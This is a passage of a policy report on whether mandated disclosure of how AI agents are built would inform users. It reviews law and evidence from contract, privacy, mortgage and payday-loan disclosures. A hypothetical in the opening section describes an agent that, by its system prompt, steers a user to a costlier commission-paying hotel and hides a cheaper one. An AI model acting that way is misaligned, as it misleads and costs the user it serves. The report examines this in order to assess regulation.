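# Whether mandatory disclosure of how AI agents are built would inform their users

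## What AI agents are made of and what companies would have to disclose

An AI agent is an AI system that works towards a goal its user sets, choosing most of the steps itself and taking actions, such as buying or sending something, with little supervision. A chatbot, by contrast, returns text and waits for the next message. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, lists Amazon, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Perplexity, Meta and Microsoft as companies that have put agents into browsers and apps since early 2025. The tasks on offer include ordering groceries, moving doctors' appointments and managing personal finances.

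Much of what shapes an AI agent's behaviour is invisible to its user. The company behind the agent writes its standing instructions, picks its model, connects it to other services and may have commercial deals with sellers the agent buys from. Lawmakers and advocates have proposed addressing this with mandated disclosure, a legal duty to give information to the other party or to the public. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* that two Democratic and two Republican senators put forward a bill in September 2026 that would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies.

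Transparency duties also stay at the core of AI bills even after legislators strip out everything else, Zweifel-Keegan observed in *A view from DC*, a commentary for a privacy professionals' association. Colorado has since followed that pattern. In May 2026 it repealed its broad AI law before the law took effect and passed a replacement that, according to Genasci Smith and colleagues, narrows companies' obligations to transparency.

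Governments have required enough disclosures about loans, food and privacy to provide evidence on whether similar rules for AI agents would inform users. Applying that evidence to agents takes some knowledge of what companies could disclose about them.

### One hotel booking, step by step

Suppose a travel company offers an agent in its app, and a user named Ruth asks it to find and book a quiet hotel in Lisbon for three nights in May, at under €180 a night.

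The agent's main model is a large language model, a program that generates text in response to text. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, describe the language model as the agent's reasoning core, around which developers add memory, tools, planning and coordination between specialised agents. The travel company steers the main model with a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives an AI system and that the user normally does not see. The prompt runs to several pages and covers tone of voice, refunds and the rule that the agent must ask before it charges a card. In one line, the company tells the agent that when several hotels meet the user's request, it should favour partner hotels, which pay the company a commission on each booking.

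The main model passes parts of the task to two other agents, called subagents. One searches for hotels and the other makes bookings. Uber uses a similar design, with specialised subagents for writing and data visualisation under a supervisor agent, according to Genasci Smith and colleagues.

Ruth's agent also has tools, which are outside functions that an agent can call. Its tools connect it to several booking sites, an email account and a payment service. A language model cannot open a website or charge a card itself, but it can generate a short structured request that names a tool and supplies the inputs. Ordinary software then carries out the request and returns the result as more text for the model to process. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) treats this ability to call tools as the critical difference between an agent and a language model alone. Finally,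 the agent has a memory that holds notes from Ruth's earlier trips, and it has access to the payment card she stored in the app.

The booking then goes as follows.

1. The software joins the system prompt, the notes from memory and Ruth's message into one long text, and the main model receives all of it. The notes record that Ruth dislikes street noise and that last autumn she accepted a room at €175 a night. On Ruth's screen: her own message.
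2. The main model generates a plan, which is to search, compare, propose, book and confirm. On Ruth's screen: "Planning your trip".
3. The main model writes an instruction for the search subagent. The subagent queries the booking sites, finds 41 hotels that fit the dates and the budget, and returns a shortlist of six. On Ruth's screen: "Searching hotels".
4. The main model compares the six. An independent hotel costs €142 a night and has a guest rating of 8.9. A partner hotel costs €168 and has a rating of 8.4. Both are quiet and both meet the request, so the line about partner hotels applies, and the main model proposes the partner hotel. On Ruth's screen: one hotel, with photographs, a price, a sentence calling it quiet and within her budget, and a button to confirm.
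5. Ruth presses the button. The booking subagent fills in the hotel's form and pays €504 with the stored card. To the hotel it looks as if Ruth made the booking herself, because agents at present use the credentials that their users share with them. On Ruth's screen: a booking reference, followed by a confirmation email.
6. The software adds a note to memory that Ruth accepted €168. On Ruth's screen: nothing.

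Everything Ruth saw was true, but she paid €78 more over three nights than she would have paid at a better-rated hotel that never appeared on her screen. Genasci Smith and colleagues imagine nearly the same case, in which an agent books a more expensive affiliated hotel and leaves out cheaper, better-reviewed ones. Their real-world example is Amazon's shopping agent. They write that its users do not learn how it weighs Amazon's products against alternatives or whether advertising relationships affect its recommendations. They infer the danger of steering from Amazon's incentives and do not report a measured case of it.

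A list of the agent's parts would not have included the fact most useful to Ruth, that the €142 hotel exists, because that fact came up during one search and then disappeared. The line about partner hotels does not determine whether she overpaid either. If the partner hotel had been the cheapest of the six, the same line would have cost her nothing. How much the word "favour" counts against a €26 difference depends on the model, and one of the main risks Zhu and colleagues list for such systems is that the way they break up goals, set priorities and reach decisions is largely unobservable. A company could therefore publish a complete and accurate list of its agent's parts without showing whether any particular customer overpaid.

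The company also chose to have the agent stop at a confirm button. Some agents pause before every action, and others run a whole task unsupervised. Without the button, Ruth would first learn the hotel's name from the confirmation email, so there would be no recommendation on screen to put a notice beside.

### What the law makes companies reveal

The European Union's AI Act, the most detailed AI statute of any large jurisdiction, does not define "agent". Nannini and colleagues regard this omission as deliberate. The legislature chose to regulate AI systems by their use rather than their architecture, so that the law would not need rewriting with each new design. As a result, two agents with the same parts can be subject to very different obligations. An agent that screens job applicants counts as high-risk and is subject to many obligations, while one that summarises meeting notes is subject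 to few.

Article 13 is the provision of the Act that comes nearest to a description of how a system works. It applies to high-risk systems, and it governs what passes from the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, to the deployer, the organisation or professional that uses the system under its own authority. The provider must supply instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". The European Commission's *Article 13* page sets out the minimum contents:

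- who the provider is and how to reach it;
- the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the circumstances that could reduce them;
- foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse;
- where relevant, how the system performs for particular groups of people, what input data it needs, and how to interpret its output;
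- changes that the provider planned in advance;
- measures for human oversight;
- computing resources, expected lifetime and maintenance;
- how to collect and read the system's logs.

It is closer to the manual for an industrial machine than to a consumer label. Ruth will not get it, for several independent reasons. The duty has not started. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Hotel booking is also not a high-risk use. The list covers matters such as recruitment, education, credit and border control. Nannini and colleagues, who sorted common agents by the rules that apply to them, put personal assistants that book travel under the lighter transparency duties and data protection law.

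Even if the agent were high-risk, Ruth would not receive the instructions, because they go to deployers and she is not one. The European Commission (2026), in guidelines of 20 July, notes that the definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. It adds that one company can be both provider and deployer. If the travel company built its own agent and also counted as the deployer, it would be giving the instructions to itself.

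Suppose instead that Ruth applies for a job and the employer's agent ranks her application. That use is high-risk, so once the rules apply, the employer will receive the instructions and Ruth will receive a notice that a high-risk system is helping to make a decision about her. The article does not explicitly require the instructions to reproduce the system prompt, name the subagents or list the tools, though a provider might cover some of this under "characteristics" or "human oversight".

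Other rules and proposals each call for a different kind of disclosure. Article 50 of the AI Act requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system. California's AB 2013 makes developers of generative AI post a summary of their training data. H.R. 8094, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would have the largest developers publish information about how they train and test their models, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026). Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* would have agents keep records of their actions for users to inspect. Some advocates go further and want companies to publish their system prompts in full.

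| Rule or proposal | What it would reveal | To whom | Is it law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Purpose, accuracy, risks, oversight and logging of a high-risk system | Deployers | Yes, but applies only from December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | That the other party is an AI system; under the Commission's guidelines, also whom an agent acts for | People who interact with it | Yes, since August 2026 |
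| FTC endorsement guidelines | Commercial connections behind an endorsement | Consumers | Guidance under existing law; its use against agents is uncertain |
| California's AB 2013 | Summary of training data | The public | Yes, since January 2026 |
| AI Advertising Disclosure Act (H.R. 10146) | That a commercial arrangement influenced a response | Users | No, a House bill |
| AI AGENT Act | Records of the agent's actions | The user, on request | No, a draft Senate bill |
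| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (H.R. 8094) | How the largest developers train and test models | The public | No, a House bill |
| Publication of system prompts | The standing instructions, word for word | The public | No, a proposal |

The *AI Advertising Disclosure Act*, proposed by Representative Seth Magaziner (2026), fits Ruth's hotel best. It would require a notice whenever a response recommends a product because of a commercial arrangement, which the bill defines as an exchange of money, data, preferential access or other consideration that influences what the AI generates. The requirement would also cover rankings, omissions and responses generated with a system prompt that a third party supplied or paid for. The notice would have to be in plain language, visible without scrolling, and shown with or before the recommendation. During a conversation, users could also ask whether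 a commercial arrangement influenced any response they received. The bill covers services with more than 50,000 monthly users. An injured person could sue for the actual loss or up to $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, and a court could triple the award for a deliberate breach.

Under that bill, the travel company would have to put a label next to the partner hotel in step 4 saying that a commission affected the recommendation. This is arguably more useful to Ruth than the wording of the line in the system prompt, but it might not give her the name or price of the independent hotel. The duty also applies to what the AI system displays and covers little of what it does. If the agent booked without stopping for approval, the first response to mention the hotel might be the confirmation, so the company could meet the bill's deadline for the notice even if Ruth had already paid. PolicySoup's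 *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026), a legislative tracker, listed the bill as being in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce.

American consumer law may already cover part of Ruth's case. The FTC's endorsement guidelines call for disclosure of connections that "might materially affect the weight or credibility" of an endorsement, and a commission from a hotel looks like such a connection. Genasci Smith and colleagues accept that the guidelines should in theory apply to agents, but say nobody knows whether regulators will enforce them when an agent acts without the consumer's direct involvement. Their main finding, that developers are not currently required to disclose conflicts of interest, therefore goes slightly further than their legal analysis. That analysis better supports the claim that nobody has yet enforced such a requirement against an agent.

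No law in force in the European Union, and none identified in these surveys of American law, entitles a consumer to a full account of an agent's components: its system prompt, models, subagents, tools and what it keeps in memory. Congress has passed no comprehensive law on agents. State laws mostly address narrow matters such as deepfakes, political advertising and chatbot notices, or decisions in listed fields such as employment, housing and insurance. Zweifel-Keegan sorts the transparency duties in state legislation into four categories, none of which is a list of components: notice that a system is automated, notice that a decision has consequences, information about the data, and explanation of the factors behind an outcome. European data protection law does apply to Ruth's agent, but it covers her personal data, not how the agent is built.

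The company may nonetheless have something close to a full account internally. Nannini and colleagues advise every provider of agents to begin legal compliance with an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. A company that did this would have most of the document that advocates of disclosure want, but it would have no general duty to show it to Ruth.

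### Five tests of "inform"

Supporters of disclosure expect different things from it. The European Commission says the aim of Article 50 is to help people make informed decisions, avoid relying too much on AI and adjust their trust in it. Backers of H.R. 8094 want the public to know more about how AI products are made. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that supports the bill, told Bloomberg Government that transparency gives companies a reason to "race to the top" on safety and privacy. That effect on companies would not depend on the public learning anything. A disclosure can achieve one of these aims and miss the rest, so this report splits "inform" into five tests.

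1. Notice. The user sees the disclosure. If the statement about partner hotels is behind a link that Ruth never presses, it fails here.
2. Understanding. The user grasps what the disclosure means for her. Ruth might read that "results may reflect commercial relationships" and not realise that the hotel in front of her pays for its advantage.
3. Decision. The user does something different as a result. Ruth might ask for the cheapest hotel that fits, or go to another app. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosure works only for a consumer who has the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and who has viable alternatives. If every travel agent on the market favours its partners, Ruth can understand the notice perfectly and have nowhere better to go.
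4. Benefit. The new decision leaves the user better off. This does not follow from the decision alone. Ruth might abandon the agent out of distrust, spend an evening on booking sites and end up in a noisier room at the same price.
5. Supplier response. The company changes its product because it must disclose something about it, and users gain from the change.

Notice, understanding, decision and benefit form a chain in which each depends on the one before. But a supplier's response to a disclosure rule can benefit users without the first three steps. Suppose the travel company learns that it must print its preference for partner hotels beside every recommendation. Its managers fear bad press and remove the preference. Ruth now gets the €142 hotel and is €78 better off, although she has opened no notice, understood nothing new about AI agents and made no different choice.

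A company can also respond to disclosure in ways that don't help users. If the law covered only the system prompt, the travel company could remove the line and train the model to prefer partner hotels instead. The published prompt would no longer show the preference, but Ruth would still pay €168. The test therefore counts a change in the product only if users gain from it.

A hypothetical example shows how much can depend on this. Suppose 1,000 people use the travel agent and 20% of them open a notice about partner hotels. Half of those who open it understand it, and a quarter of that half, or 25 people, can act on it to their advantage.

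0.20 × 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.025

So of the 1,000 users, 200 open the notice, 100 understand it and 25 benefit, or 2.5%. Even if the company put the notice on the main screen and everyone read it, only 125 would benefit, or 12.5%, with the other proportions unchanged. The other 875 would have read it for no benefit. To help more people than that, the company would have to write the notice more clearly or give people a way to act on it, such as a button that shows the cheapest hotel meeting their request.

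Suppose all 1,000 users overpay by €78, as Ruth did. The 25 people whom the notice helps directly save €1,950 in total. If the company drops its preference for partner hotels, all 1,000 users save, for a total of €78,000. A disclosure with a one-in-forty chance of making the company drop the preference would therefore save users as much, on average, as the notice's direct effect. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the company's change, because a company that gives up commissions may try to recover the money through a booking fee. Even so, low readership alone cannot show that a disclosure failed. A researcher would also have to compare what companies sold, and at what price, before and after the rule.

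## Contract terms and privacy notices

A company required to describe its agent in full would probably post the description behind a link, as companies already do with contract terms and privacy policies. Researchers have measured how many people open those documents, how long they keep them open, and whether clearer wording helps.

### How many people read the terms

The most informative figures come from records of ordinary shopping. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2009) used data for January 2007 from American households that had installed a program recording every web page they visited. The study covered 66 companies that sold software or gave it away on their own websites. Each company posted its licence agreement, the contract that sets out what a customer may do with the software and what the company owes if it fails. None required shoppers to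 click "I agree" before paying, so anyone who opened the agreement chose to. The study counted every visit to the agreement's page that lasted at least one second.

In 120,545 visits to the sites that charged for software, shoppers opened an agreement 55 times, or about once in 2,200 visits. Some visitors may only have wanted a manual, so the researchers also looked at shoppers who had started to pay. Of these 3,534 shoppers, six (0.17%) had opened the agreement at some point in the month, the highest rate the researchers found among retail shoppers under any definition. Half of the visitors who opened an agreement left within 29 seconds, although the average agreement was 2,277 words long and would take eight to ten minutes to read. In the published version, Bakos and colleagues (2014) extended the sample to 90 companies and again found one or two readers in every 1,000 shoppers.

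People can also open a document without taking in much of it. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch recruited 543 people to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Its terms of service said that NameDrop would share users' data with the National Security Agency and with employers, and that users would give up their first-born child as payment. Ninety-eight percent of participants missed these clauses. About three quarters skipped the privacy policy by pressing a quick-join button, and the rest spent an average of 73 seconds on it. All participants saw the terms of service and spent an average of 51 seconds on them. IBTimes UK reported that the policy was 7,977 words long and the terms 4,316, so someone reading 250 words a minute could have read about a twentieth of either document in the average time spent on it.

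Volunteers testing an invented website have little at stake, so the experiment may make people look more careless than they are. But the software shoppers were choosing real products, many with their own money, and hardly any of them opened the contract.

Privacy policies take so long to read that people have a good reason not to read them. In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, McDonald and Cranor (2008) estimated how long it would take an American to read the policy of every website she visited, once a year. They measured the policies of 75 popular sites, which had a median length of 2,514 words, and allowed ten minutes to read each one. From industry data, they estimated that the average person visited 1,462 different sites a year.

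1,462 sites × 10 minutes ÷ 60 ≈ 244 hours a year

Reading privacy policies in full would have taken people 40 minutes a day, at a time when they spent about 72 minutes a day online. Skimming would still have taken 154 hours a year, based on a test in which 212 participants needed about six minutes per policy to find the answer to one simple question.

McDonald and Cranor also estimated that the reading would cost the whole country $781 billion a year. This figure depends heavily on how they valued people's time. They valued an hour at work at twice the average wage and an hour at home at a quarter of it, so almost four fifths of the total comes from reading done at work. If people did all of it at home, the cost would fall to about $240 billion. The estimate in hours is more reliable, though it also involves some guesswork, because nobody had measured how many sites people visit in a year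 and the researchers extrapolated from monthly counts.

### Whether a few careful readers protect everyone

Skipping the terms would do little harm if other people's reading led sellers to offer good ones. Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde made this case in 1979, and lawyers call it the informed-minority argument. A seller usually cannot tell which customers read the contract, so it offers everyone the same terms. If enough customers read the terms and refuse to buy on bad ones, the seller does better by offering good terms, which non-readers then get too. American scholars have used the argument for decades to oppose regulation of standard contracts, and courts have relied on it too.

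Everything depends on how many readers are enough. Call the price of the product *p*, the extra cost of offering a good term *c*, and the share of customers who read *r*. Suppose that every reader refuses to buy on bad terms, that everyone else buys regardless, and that the seller has no other costs. With good terms the seller earns *p* − *c* from every customer. With bad terms it earns the full *p*, but only from the non-readers, who make up 1 − *r* of the total. Good terms pay when

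*p* − *c* > (1 − *r*) × *p*, which simplifies to *r* > *c* ÷ *p*.

So the share of buyers who read the agreement has to exceed the cost of the good term divided by the product's price. Bakos and colleagues estimated that cost from technical support, one of the terms that matter most to software buyers. Companies that sold a year of support separately charged a median of 20% of the product's price, which the researchers used as a rough figure for the cost of good terms. On that estimate, one buyer in five would have to read the agreement, but at most one in about 600 did.

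The median price of the sellers' main products was $64. At that price, supporting 1,000 customers for a year would cost the seller $12,800, while refusing would lose it the two customers who read the agreement and the $128 they would have paid. The argument could still hold for terms that cost almost nothing, such as a slightly fairer clause on where to settle disputes, but those are seldom the terms customers care about.

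Customers might also learn about bad terms from a review or a news story, without opening the contract. Bakos and colleagues checked 25 popular sites that sometimes discuss licence agreements. In 148,552 shopping sessions, three people looked at a page with information about such an agreement, and two of them were downloading a program that analyses agreements automatically.

Even so, sellers did not strip their contracts to the legal minimum. Bakos and colleagues mention an earlier collection of licences in which about three quarters of the companies promised free support, most often for a year. It is very unlikely that people reading the licences forced companies to offer this. Reputation is a more likely explanation, though the researchers could not test it with browsing data. A customer whose program breaks soon finds out whether the company will help, and can tell others. Reputation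 is a weaker check on terms whose effects customers never see, as with Ruth, who would not know to complain about the €142 hotel she never saw.

### Shorter and clearer notices

Bakos and colleagues concluded in 2014 that access was no longer the obstacle, since comparing terms online is so easy. The work of reading and understanding the terms stops people, which suggests the familiar remedy of simplifying the notices.

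Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016), in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, tested simplified privacy notices in an online survey about risky sexual behaviour, a subject on which most people care about privacy. Respondents saw different versions of the same notice. The University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate* describes the design as Ben-Shahar and Chilton first presented it. Six versions followed the recommended practices on titles, examples, layout and plain wording to varying degrees, and a control group saw a blank screen. The clearest version said outright that the researchers would sell respondents' answers and pass them to insurance companies.

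The format made little or no difference to what respondents understood, what they revealed about themselves or what rights they thought they had. Warning boxes that highlighted the least expected terms did no better. Respondents said they were satisfied with the policy, even those who had seen the blank screen. Ben-Shahar had already published a book arguing that disclosure fails, which might be a reason for suspicion, but he and Chilton circulated their draft and its predictions before collecting the data.

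An experiment by Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler makes it less plausible that the simple notice failed only because respondents skipped it. They showed 1,441 Americans extracts from the privacy policies of Facebook and Google. Some people got older wording, so vague that critics said it failed to tell users what the companies did, and others got newer, far more explicit wording. The participants read closely, but the wording had no measurable effect on what they thought they had agreed to. Many believed they had authorised practices they found highly intrusive, even when the vague text did not authorise them. Strahilevitz's explanation is that lawyers look at the words, while other people assume from experience that companies are allowed to do such things.

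British trials had more encouraging results. The Behavioural Insights Team (2019), a consultancy that the UK government hired to study online terms, wrote a guide for businesses based on six online experiments. The guide recommends presenting key terms as questions and answers, adding icons, and giving information in short pieces when it matters. It also advises telling customers how long a policy takes to read, which encourages more of them to open it. It lists shorter terms and simpler language among the techniques with mixed evidence, so its view of this most common remedy is close to Ben-Shahar and Chilton's. The trials mainly improved comprehension, which does not necessarily change what people choose.

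Notices that change what people do may not change it for the better. The American Marketing Association's *The Bulletproof Glass Effect* (2023) reports a field experiment in which researchers varied how visible a privacy notice was. Prominently displaying detailed protections could drive customers away, even when the protections were strong, much as bulletproof glass in a house makes a visitor wonder whether the neighbourhood is safe. Notices helped when customers already had a reason for distrust.

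### Apple's privacy labels

Since December 2020 Apple has required app developers to fill in a privacy label, a short standard summary of the data an app collects and why. The summary appears on the app's page in the App Store, and tapping it opens the details. It resembles the label on a packet of food, and it was the first simplified privacy notice to reach a mass market. (Cookie banners and app permissions work differently, because they ask the user for a decision.)

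Apple does not check the labels. In *Lalaine*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2022) ran 5,102 apps, recorded the data the apps sent over the internet and compared it with what the labels declared. They found that 3,423 apps, or 67%, broke Apple's rules, mostly by leaving something out of the label. The share across the whole App Store is probably lower, because the researchers had picked many of these apps for using sensitive data or for having a label that contradicted the privacy policy.

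Much of the error came from developers not knowing what their apps collected, rather than from deliberate lying. Developers build apps partly out of other companies' code, for advertising or for counting users, and Apple holds them responsible for declaring what that code collects. Xiao and colleagues examined 18 guides that suppliers of such code had written to help developers complete the label, and judged 14 of them wrong, incomplete or vague. One supplier, Flurry, collected precise locations from 76 apps but did not tell developers in its guide to declare location. The problem has persisted in apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset, where *AVP-Inspect* (2026) found that 63% of label violations involved data that the label did not mention, and identified third-party services as a likely reason.

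Labels also go out of date. Balash, Ali and Wu (2022), in *Longitudinal Analysis of Privacy Labels in the Apple App Store*, followed 1.6 million apps for more than a year. Nearly two years after the labels launched, 70.1% of the apps had one, but developers almost never changed a label once they had filled it in.

*Data Safety vs. App Privacy* (2023) found that both iPhone and Android users had difficulty understanding their privacy labels. *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) cites earlier interviews in which most users called the labels helpful but misread unfamiliar terms and were confused by the structure. According to research summarised in *Disclosure Divergence* (2026), the labels answer only a minority of users' questions about privacy and leave out matters such as who receives shared data.

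Yet labels seem to affect what people download. *Honesty is the Best Policy* also cites a finding that demand for an app falls when its label reveals that it collects sensitive information. Some users must therefore notice the labels and act on them, which is more than licence agreements achieved. But because some labels are wrong, developers who declare everything lose customers to developers who declare less, and a user who avoids an app with a full label may end up with one that collects just as much. *Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps* (2026) describes the labels it examined as "largely symbolic" and recommends that app stores check them against privacy policies and the apps' behaviour.

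### Ben-Shahar and Schneider's case against disclosure

The American law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, collected several hundred disclosure statutes from three states, on subjects ranging from pawnshops to dog breeders, and surveyed the research on whether such rules work. They concluded that mandated disclosure chronically fails. In their 2014 book, *More Than You Wanted to Know*, they call it perhaps "the most common and least successful regulatory technique in American law".

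Their stronger claim is that nobody can repair mandatory disclosure. It works only if people want to make each decision carefully, and most people would rather not. It also requires legislators to pick the right facts, companies to report them properly, and customers to find, understand and use them. Simplifying the disclosure doesn't make a complicated choice simple, and a summary short enough to read leaves out things that matter.

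Even a perfect notice would have to compete with all the others for people's attention. Ben-Shahar and Schneider call this the accumulation problem. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (The Regulatory Review), they compare attention to a common pasture that every legislature grazes and none looks after. A regulator may design one excellent mortgage form, but the borrower receives it in a stack of at least 50. Ben-Shahar and Schneider offer no general replacement for disclosure. They argue that if disclosure does nothing, dropping it does no harm and lets legislators ask which problems need a real remedy.

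Ben-Shahar (2017) testified to Congress that, based on his research, simplified privacy disclosures would not change the behaviour of consumers or the companies that collect their data. His experiment with Chilton supports the claim about consumers, but it measured survey respondents, so it could not have detected companies changing their practices.

One critic, writing in The Regulatory Review, focuses on that gap. The critic argues that the book assumes disclosure works only through customers, and so overlooks successes that came about in other ways. After Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, published ratings of dialysis centres, death rates fell at the poorly rated centres, although the ratings had no effect on overall patient numbers. Large water utilities cut their violations by 30% to 44% once they had to report contaminants, even though their customers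 could hardly switch to another supplier. Before the first mandatory reports came out, some large companies had already promised to cut toxic pollution by as much as 90%.

These cases seriously weaken the claim that disclosure cannot work, though they vary in strength. A dialysis centre with an unusually bad year would tend to improve the next year without any rating, and a promise to cut pollution does not show that pollution fell. Unlike licence agreements, these cases all involved rules that made organisations publish a measure of harm or quality that outsiders could compare. The same is true of the best-known consumer successes, in food labelling and restaurant hygiene.

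Lauren Willis, also a law professor, agrees that disclosure fails, but in The Regulatory Review's *Mistaking the Symptom for the Disease* she argues that the underlying problem is weak regulation, for which disclosure serves as a "fig leaf". The law lets companies impose almost any term as long as they disclose it somewhere. A company that makes thousands of sales has good reason to draft pages of terms in its own favour, while a customer making a single purchase has too little at stake to justify reading them. Removing the disclosure rule would not change that imbalance. Willis would instead stop companies from using disclosure as a defence when they treat customers unfairly, and in later work she proposes making them prove that customers understand what they bought.

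Some experimental evidence supports her worry that unread terms still hurt people. *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* (Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, 2019) reports four studies which found that fine print affects consumers when they later discover that a seller deceived them and that the contract they never read contained the truth. The fine print protects the seller if it discourages them from complaining.

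*TMI?* (Bubb 2015) objects that Ben-Shahar and Schneider's thesis is too broad. They show that disclosure rarely equips people to deliberate well, which is the aim of most disclosure laws. But some disclosures aim more modestly to push people in one direction by appealing to quick, intuitive judgement. Bubb criticises those too, but says the book's main argument does not apply to them. He would test each disclosure separately, without presuming that it succeeds or fails. That seems right, given that licence agreements went unread while privacy labels, despite their faults, affected demand.

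### A long document about an agent's parts

If a law required the travel company to publish a full description of Ruth's agent, covering its system prompt, models, subagents, tools and memory, the document would be much more like a licence agreement than a hygiene grade. It would be long and technical, with no score to compare with another agent's, and users would not see it where they make their decision.

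If people opened it as often as they opened software licences, two users in 1,000 would see it. The earlier example assumed that 200 would. Keeping its other assumptions, that half of those who open the document understand it and a quarter of those can act on it, gives

0.002 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.00025,

or one user in 4,000. Even that is probably generous, given that half of the people who opened a licence were gone in 29 seconds. Users of agents could turn out to be more curious than software shoppers were in 2007. But people hand a task to an agent to save time, and a document of 8,000 words, about the length of NameDrop's privacy policy, takes half an hour to read. Someone who used five agents and read each document again after a monthly update would spend 32 hours a year on it.

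The few users who read disclosures carefully would not protect those who don't. A company has reason to drop its preference for partner hotels only if the share of users who read the disclosure is greater than the cost of the change divided by what the company earns (*r* > *c* ÷ *p*). If two users in 1,000 read it, the change would have to cost less than 0.2% of those earnings, and commissions are likely to be worth far more than that. Pressure would have to come from people who read on behalf of others, such as journalists or regulators. Even a one-in-4,000 chance of such pressure succeeding would benefit users as much as all their own reading.

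The errors in Apple's labels suggest that the document would also contain mistakes. The travel company may rent its model from one supplier and its booking tool from another, and would depend on them to say what their products do, as app developers depended on Flurry. It could also change the system prompt at any time and forget to update the published description. Unless someone checked the document, readers could not tell whether it was still accurate.

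This evidence gives little reason to oppose a single sentence beside the confirm button saying that the hotel pays a commission. The British trials supported giving short information at the moment of choice, and Ruth could act on that sentence by asking for other hotels. The long document might even leave her worse off. If she later found out about the €142 hotel and complained, the company could reply that it had disclosed its preference for partners on page nine, unless the law requiring the document also barred its use as a defence.

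## Loan costs and advisers' conflicts of interest

Disclosure is more likely to work for loans than for software licences. The facts that matter are mostly prices, the sums are large enough to deserve attention, and borrowers must handle some paperwork to get the money. Researchers can also track what borrowers pay afterwards, so they can estimate how much a disclosure saved people and compare that with the savings from a limit on what lenders may charge.

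### Mortgage forms

American mortgage lenders must give borrowers standard forms that set out the cost of the loan. In *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures*, Lacko and Pappalardo (2007) tested these forms for the FTC on 819 people who had recently taken out a mortgage. Participants received the papers for two invented loans and answered up to 25 questions about them. Half used the official forms, and the other half used a new three-page form that the researchers had designed, with a summary of the key costs on the first page. Everyone had the papers in hand and a reason to look at them, so the test measured how well people understood the forms, not whether borrowers normally read them.

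| What people failed to identify | Official forms | Redesigned form |
|---|---|---|
| The total up-front cost | 87% | 22% |
| Charges for optional credit insurance | 74% | 30% |
| A penalty for refinancing within two years | 68% | 44% |
| The amount of the loan | 51% | 13% |
| Which of the two loans was cheaper | 37% | 24% |
| A large lump sum due at the end | 30% | 30% |

On average, people answered 61% of the questions correctly with the official forms and 80% with the new one. The forms that borrowers received may have been even worse than the official ones tested, because the researchers used a version with more information than the law required. The new form helped most with complicated loans and helped borrowers with good and poor credit about equally.

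Ben-Shahar and Chilton found no comparable gain from simplifying a privacy notice. One reason may be that Lacko and Pappalardo did more than simplify. Their largest gain was on the total up-front cost, which the official forms did not have to state. Even so, a quarter of people with the new form could not tell which loan was cheaper, which is what someone shopping for a mortgage most needs to know. The new form also highlighted the lump sum due at the end of the loan, and just as many people missed it.

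The experiment does not show that people with a better form would have taken out cheaper mortgages. Lacko and Pappalardo also interviewed 36 recent borrowers about their loans. Some had spent considerable time comparing offers but still misunderstood the loan they took out, and some seemed to first learn of its costs during the interview. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress established in 2010, later drew up simpler forms, and the FTC's staff expected borrowers to find them easier to understand.

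### Payday loans

A payday loan is a small loan due on the borrower's next payday. The lender typically charges $15 to $17 for every $100 borrowed, and borrowers who cannot repay on time often renew the loan and pay the fee again. American law requires lenders to state the annual percentage rate (APR), which is the cost of the loan as a yearly percentage. A fee of $17 per $100 for 14 days is an APR of about 443%.

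Bertrand and Morse (2009), in *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing*, tested whether presenting the cost of a payday loan differently would change what borrowers did. In 2008 a large payday lender let them print messages on the envelopes its cashiers used to hand over the money. The experiment ran for two weeks in each of 77 stores across 11 states, and each store switched envelopes from day to day in a random order. One envelope compared the loan's APR with the rates on a credit card, a car loan and a subprime mortgage. Another added up the fees on a $300 loan, from $45 for two weeks to $270 for three months, and compared them with the cost of the same debt on a credit card, from $2.50 to $15. A third showed how many times people typically renew a loan before paying it off. A control group got the lender's ordinary envelope.

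The researchers then followed the accounts of 1,441 borrowers for about four months. People in the control group took out a loan in 54% of their pay periods. The dollar envelope reduced that share by 5.9 percentage points, or about 11%. The APR and renewal envelopes reduced it by 3.5 and 3.7 points, but in the main analysis both effects could have been due to chance. On average, the dollar envelope reduced borrowing by $55 per pay period, and the APR envelope reduced it by $38.

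A telephone survey of 185 participants suggests why dollars might work better than a rate. About half did not know the APR of a typical payday loan. Many of those who gave an answer put it at around 15%, apparently confusing the fee per $100 with a yearly rate. When the researchers asked what it would cost to borrow $300 for three months, most of those who answered gave the fee for a single pay period. The envelope did the sum for them:

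$45 × 6 two-week periods = $270

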